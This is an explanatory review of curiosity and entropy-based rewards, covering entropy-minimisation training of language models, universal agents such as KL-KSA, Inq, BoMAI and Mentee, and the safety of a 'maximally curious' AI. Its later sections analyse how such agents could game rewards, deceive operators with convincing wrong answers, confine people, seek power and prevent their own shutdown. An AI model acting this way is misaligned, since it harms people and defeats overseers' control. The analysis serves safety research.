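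*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* describes EMPO, a method that measures entropy over the meanings of whole answers, so that "0.5" and "one half" count as the same answer. If 12 of 16 answers share one meaning and the other four share another, the entropy is 0.81 bits. EMPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics tests from 33.7% to 51.6%.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that lowering entropy brings out reasoning abilities that pretrained models already have. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) calls their analysis of the effect limited, but a 2026 follow-up, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, supports their conclusion. It reports substantial gains in mathematics, logic and coding from one unlabelled example and about ten training steps, which is very little material for learning new mathematics. The researchers trained their 7-billion-parameter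 model from scratch on data without any test problems, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. They found that the method makes already probable tokens more probable.

Rewarding a model for confidence should improve its accuracy only where its most probable answer is usually right. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time and each of five wrong answers 8% of the time. Training it to always give its most probable answer raises its accuracy to 100%. But if it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time, the same training lowers its accuracy to zero.

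The reward also has its own dark-room problem. Under its formula, a model that answered every question with the same sentence, and was certain of every token, would have zero entropy and earn the highest possible reward. A run of ten training steps may be too short for a model to reach that state.

Lower entropy may not be necessary for the gains. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* discusses an earlier experiment in which training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to maximise entropy, without any reward for correct answers, improved its MATH500 score by 27.4%. If opposite objectives can both raise a score, the rise alone doesn't show that either one taught the model to reason.

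### Rewards for unfamiliar answers

As ordinary RLVR makes successful answers more probable, the entropy of the model's outputs can fall so far that the model stops trying alternatives. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls this entropy collapse and adds one of two curiosity bonuses to the reward for correct answers to counter it.

The simpler bonus is the average surprisal of the tokens in the model's own response. The model draws each token from the distribution whose entropy RENT penalises, so the surprisal summed over a response equals, on average, the summed entropy. The bonus therefore rewards what RENT penalises, and the two methods are opposed in the same way as Shannon-KSA and the log ξ agent.

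A model could exploit an unlimited bonus by writing improbable nonsense, so Dai and colleagues limit the bonus to a fraction of the reward for correctness. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and the bonus is half the average surprisal, up to a limit of ¼. Take confident answers with an average surprisal of 0.1 and hesitant ones with 0.5, and suppose that their average entropies are the same:

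| Answer | Correctness reward | With the curiosity bonus | Confidence reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 1 | 1.05 | −0.1 |
| Correct and hesitant | 1 | 1.25 | −0.5 |
| Wrong and confident | −1 | −0.95 | −0.1 |
| Wrong and hesitant | −1 | −0.75 | −0.5 |

With the bonus, hesitant correct answers get the highest reward and confident wrong answers get the lowest. Dai and colleagues prove that training then raises the probability of unfamiliar correct answers, and lowers that of confident mistakes, by the largest factor. The confidence reward gives confident mistakes the same score as confident correct answers.

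They tested the bonus on Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model. Ordinary RLVR raised its average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 9.2% to 48.2%, and adding the bonus raised it to 50.6%. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the bonus raised the score from about 21% to about 23.5%. It also raised the share of 2024 problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts from 41.9% to 48.5%, so it helped the model find answers it would otherwise have missed.

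When Dai and colleagues left the bonus at full strength throughout training, the average score was 48.2%, the same as with no bonus. They got the best result by keeping it strong early in training and then cutting it abruptly. KL-KSA needs no such schedule, because its expected information gain shrinks as it learns. A language model can always write something improbable, whether or not it learns anything by doing so, so the designer has to decide when to end the bonus.

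Dai and colleagues' other bonus is closer to information gain. Some training methods use a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward an unfinished answer will bring. They gave the critic several output heads, trained each on a different random part of the data, and rewarded the model for text on which the heads disagreed. The disagreement shrank during training and was larger for questions unlike those in the training data. Using sixteen heads raised the average score from 46.5% to 48.6%, while using two barely raised it.

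Dai and colleagues also found that ordinary RLVR damages the signal that confidence rewards depend on. Early in training, the model was more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. This gap later disappeared, a change they call calibration collapse. With the surprisal bonus, the gap lasted throughout training. This suggests that a confidence reward could become less useful after long training with ordinary RLVR, although these experiments didn't test that.

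The results don't show which reward is better in general. RENT's gains are measured against the model before any training on the task, whereas the curiosity bonus adds about two points to a much larger gain from training on checked answers. A confidence reward is worth trying if there are no known answers and the model's most probable answer is already right more often than not. If a program can check the answers, the evidence better supports a temporary curiosity bonus.

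### Outputs and observations

These rewards differ from the utilities of universal agents because they concern the language model's own tokens, which are its actions. In the theory, surprisal concerns the observation that follows an action, and the agent calculates it after choosing that action. Suppose a log ξ agent chooses at random which of two blank signals to watch. Its surprisal is still zero, because it knows what it will see once it has chosen. RENT would penalise a language model for choosing at random in the same way.

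A model working on a mathematics problem also receives no new evidence about the world while it writes. The answer follows from the question, so an agent with unlimited computation would already know it and gain no information. The model is uncertain because its ability to calculate is limited, and the theory of universal agents leaves out such limits. The critic's heads come closer to the theory because they predict the answer-checking program's verdict, which the model doesn't choose.

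If a language model searches the web or talks to people, its outputs do lead to observations. But a reward for confidence in its own wording would still not measure how predictable the replies are. A model could assign high probability to every word of its question and still be unable to predict the answer.

### Exploring in proportion to information gain

A designer can also use information gain to decide when an agent should explore, without changing the agent's goal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) did this in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* with a reward-seeking agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq normally takes the action with the highest expected reward, but it sometimes takes a step of an "expedition", a plan that would bring the most information over a fixed number of steps.

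Inq considers expeditions of every length m, including those it could have started a few steps ago. At each time step, it follows a given expedition with probability

min{1 / (m²(m + 1)), η · expected information gain},

where η is a constant that the designer sets. The first term limits the total probability of exploring to 1. The second makes Inq less likely to explore as it learns. With η at 1, a one-step expedition that offers 0.05 bits has a probability of 5%, while one that offers 3 bits has the maximum probability of 50%.

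Inq decides again at every step whether to continue an expedition. For a ten-step expedition, the probability of continuing is at most 1 in 1,100 at each step, so the chance of choosing to continue all ten times is at most about 1 in 10³⁰. The proof requires only that this chance be above zero, which is one reason it gives no useful estimate of how long learning takes.

Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including stochastic ones, as long as it doesn't look further and further ahead as it ages. The argument resembles the one for KL-KSA. Inq explores less and less as its expeditions have less information left to find, and by the time it rarely explores, it predicts well enough to choose the plan with the most reward. Inq would therefore notice that the neglected action now brings the maximum reward, whereas AIXI might never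 notice.

They compared Inq with two other agents in mazes like those of Aslanides. One was Lattimore's BayesExp, and the other used Thompson sampling, which picks one candidate environment at random, by weight, and acts for a while as if it were true. All three did about equally well on a 10-by-10 grid. On a 20-by-20 grid, Inq and BayesExp did better, probably because the Thompson sampling agent often picked candidates in which the reward was too far away for its six-step planner to reach, and then moved at random.

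None of these mazes contained traps. Cohen and colleagues warn that their theorem doesn't guarantee good results, because it compares Inq's performance only with the best still possible from its current situation. An agent that destroyed itself at the first step and received no reward afterwards would also count as optimal, since no policy could do better from that point.

### Why guaranteed optimality is dangerous

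A year later, the same researchers showed that this warning applies to every agent with such a guarantee. In their 2020 paper on curiosity and the cat, Cohen and colleagues assume that the true environment offers no "heaven", meaning no course of action whose value approaches that of receiving the maximum reward forever. They then prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try everything:

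1. Suppose the agent tries some plan only a finite number of times, although the situation in which it could try the plan keeps recurring.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves like the true one until the agent tries the plan once more, and then gives the maximum reward forever. If the plan is computable, so is this environment.
3. The agent never tries the plan again, so it receives the same observations and rewards in both environments and behaves the same way in both.
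4. In the second environment, it therefore falls short of the best possible value over and over again, which contradicts its guarantee.

The agent must therefore try every computable plan infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. If one of these plans has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time it is tried, the agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. Eventually the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to cause its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation because they argue that an advanced agent in the real world could lose that ability only by losing much of what it can do. A slightly weaker result applies to weakly optimal agents. Inq, BayesExp and the agent that uses Thompson sampling all have to try everything even if the environment offers a heaven.

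Cohen and colleagues add that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He never tried, so he may have missed an enormous benefit, but an agent guaranteed to become optimal would have had to jump. From this point of view, AIXI's tendency to stop exploring looks sensible. In one of their examples, a safe action always earns ½, while another earns nothing until an unknown date, which may never come, and 1 from then on. An agent like AIXI should test the second action at the start. After a failed test at step 100, it assigns a probability of about 99% to the date never coming, and another test would give up more reward than it could be expected to gain.

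The theorem doesn't cover KL-KSA, but Inq explores using KL-KSA's measure of information, so that measure alone doesn't protect an agent from traps. The two agents behave differently because their plans differ in length. The earlier door, for example, leads to an inescapable trap with probability 0.1. If the agent would have to walk to reach the other 20 bits of information, a patient KL-KSA still leaves the door until last. But one of Inq's expeditions lasts a single step, and over a single step the door offers the most information, 0.469 bits. With η at 1, Inq has at least a 46.9% chance of opening the door at every step it spends beside it.

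KL-KSA's caution is also limited, because it counts something as a trap only if its own learning would suffer. An action that ruins life for everyone else may therefore not count as a trap.

### Leaving exploration to a human

Cohen and his co-authors propose that a person do the exploring. They have designed two agents, BoMAI and Mentee, that seek reward and use expected information gain only to decide when to ask a human mentor to take over.

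*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room, where a human operator reads its messages and enters its rewards. It acts in episodes and tries to maximise only the current episode's reward. Opening the door ends the episode, so the episode's rewards are fixed before the agent's actions can affect the outside world. The agent therefore has nothing to gain from seeking power outside the room.

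The mentor chooses all the actions in some episodes. The probability of such an episode is η times the information BoMAI expects to gain from it, about both the world and the mentor's habits, capped at 1. If η is 0.1 and the agent starts with 100 bits of uncertainty, it can expect at most 1,000 episodes in which this probability is 10% or more. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI's need for the mentor fades and that its reward eventually at least matches what the mentor would earn.

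The safety argument has a gap that Cohen and colleagues try to close with an assumption. BoMAI might come to believe that someone outside could later change the computer's record of its reward, which would give it a reason to influence that person. To prevent this, its prior penalises candidate environments that need more memory to simulate an episode. This works only if, as they assume, every accurate model that includes such outside interference needs more memory than a model of the true environment. BoMAI also still has a reason to give the operator convincing but wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues don't consider that failure dangerous, because people can discover and correct such mistakes.

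Mentee, from the 2020 paper, works without a sealed room or episodes. In its test maze, each tile had a 20% chance of being a trap that gives a reward of −30 forever. Its mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor, and more than Inq, BayesExp and the Thompson sampling agent, which all explored until they fell into a trap. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of its steps.

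KL-KSA has to work out for itself that an action leads to a trap, whereas Mentee can rely on what its mentor knows. The mentor doesn't need to recognise every danger, because people seldom carry out long, unfamiliar sequences of actions by chance. But Mentee is only as safe as its mentor while exploring, and it may still fall into a trap when it acts alone on a mistaken belief. It is also guaranteed only to do at least as well as its mentor, while Inq is guaranteed to do as well as possible.

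### Would either objective be safe in a powerful agent?

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the most suitable agent for artificial general intelligence because it keeps interacting with the real environment, while the other agents they study use the delusion box to deceive themselves. Their conclusion is about their early entropy seeker, but the reason applies better to KL-KSA, which a box of random bits can't attract. It is a reason to think that the agent would do what its designers specified, but it doesn't establish whether people would be safe around it.

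Published objections to knowledge seekers include the survival motive that Ring and Orseau describe and Hibbard's warning about harmful steps towards knowledge. In their paper on BoMAI, Cohen and colleagues argue more generally that an AI more capable than people in every domain and indifferent to their concerns would threaten humanity's existence, just as people threaten many species without wishing them harm. They also cite Steve Omohundro's thesis that an agent with almost any goal is likely to seek power, because power makes most goals easier to reach.

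KL-KSA's utility depends only on how its beliefs change, so human welfare isn't part of it. If a harmless experiment would yield 3 bits of information and a deadly one 3.1, KL-KSA prefers the deadly one, unless the deaths would reduce the information it could gain later. It would also have a use for more laboratories, computers and energy. These points, and the ones below about surprise minimisers, are inferences from the definitions.

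The log ξ agent's utility doesn't include human welfare either. Whether it has a reason to keep operating depends on what it expects to happen if it stops. If it would still receive observations but couldn't act on them, it has a reason to stay in control and keep its surroundings predictable. But if its death counts as zero utility, it prefers death to a noisy life, as described earlier.

People are a source of noise for such an agent. Suppose a person's behaviour adds 0.1 bits of surprisal per step that learning could not remove, or 100,000 bits over a million steps. The rule for the lever that may stop the coin flips applies here, with 0.1 bits of noise per step instead of 1. If an attempt to remove or confine the person had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and added no surprisal beyond the uncertainty about whether it would succeed, the agent would try it with as few as 115 steps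 left.

The agent might also get away from the person by moving to an empty room or using a delusion box. Small learned agents have used both approaches, catching butterflies in one world and hiding from moving particles in another. Hiding may be easier, but it works only as long as nobody can open the door or switch off the power. A capable surprise minimiser that foresaw such an interruption would have a reason to prevent it. For KL-KSA, unpredictable people are a problem only if they interfere with its experiments.

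### The "maximally curious" proposal

When Elon Musk introduced his company xAI in July 2023, he argued that the safest AI would be maximally curious and would try to understand the universe. He said it would favour humanity because humanity is much more interesting than its absence. Cohen and colleagues' argument about indifference, published four years earlier, is a general reply to this view. People threaten many species that they are curious about, so being interesting does not guarantee safety.

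Musk's argument was informal, and whether the formal results support it depends on what "curious" means. An agent that seeks improbable observations is an entropy seeker and may prefer a television showing static to any human being. The results give Musk's argument some support if "curious" means seeking information, which makes the agent a KL-KSA. Suppose a KL-KSA could learn 5 bits by studying a city and 50 bits from an instrument it could build only by demolishing the city. A patient agent would study the city first, for a total of 55 bits, because demolition would destroy information it could still collect. It would put off demolition just as it would put off going through the door that may lead to a trap.

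But the agent would still demolish the city eventually, once it expected to learn more from the instrument. If it had too little time for both, it would build the instrument at once. People keep producing new things to learn about, but as the agent came to understand them, a growing share of what it couldn't predict in their behaviour would be noise, which has no value to it. An interest in people also doesn't imply concern for them, since an agent could learn from people by confining them and experimenting on them.

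A designer who wanted the agent to protect people would have to add their welfare to its utility. Exploring could then lower that utility, so the agent would face the trade-off between exploration and exploitation that a pure knowledge seeker avoids.
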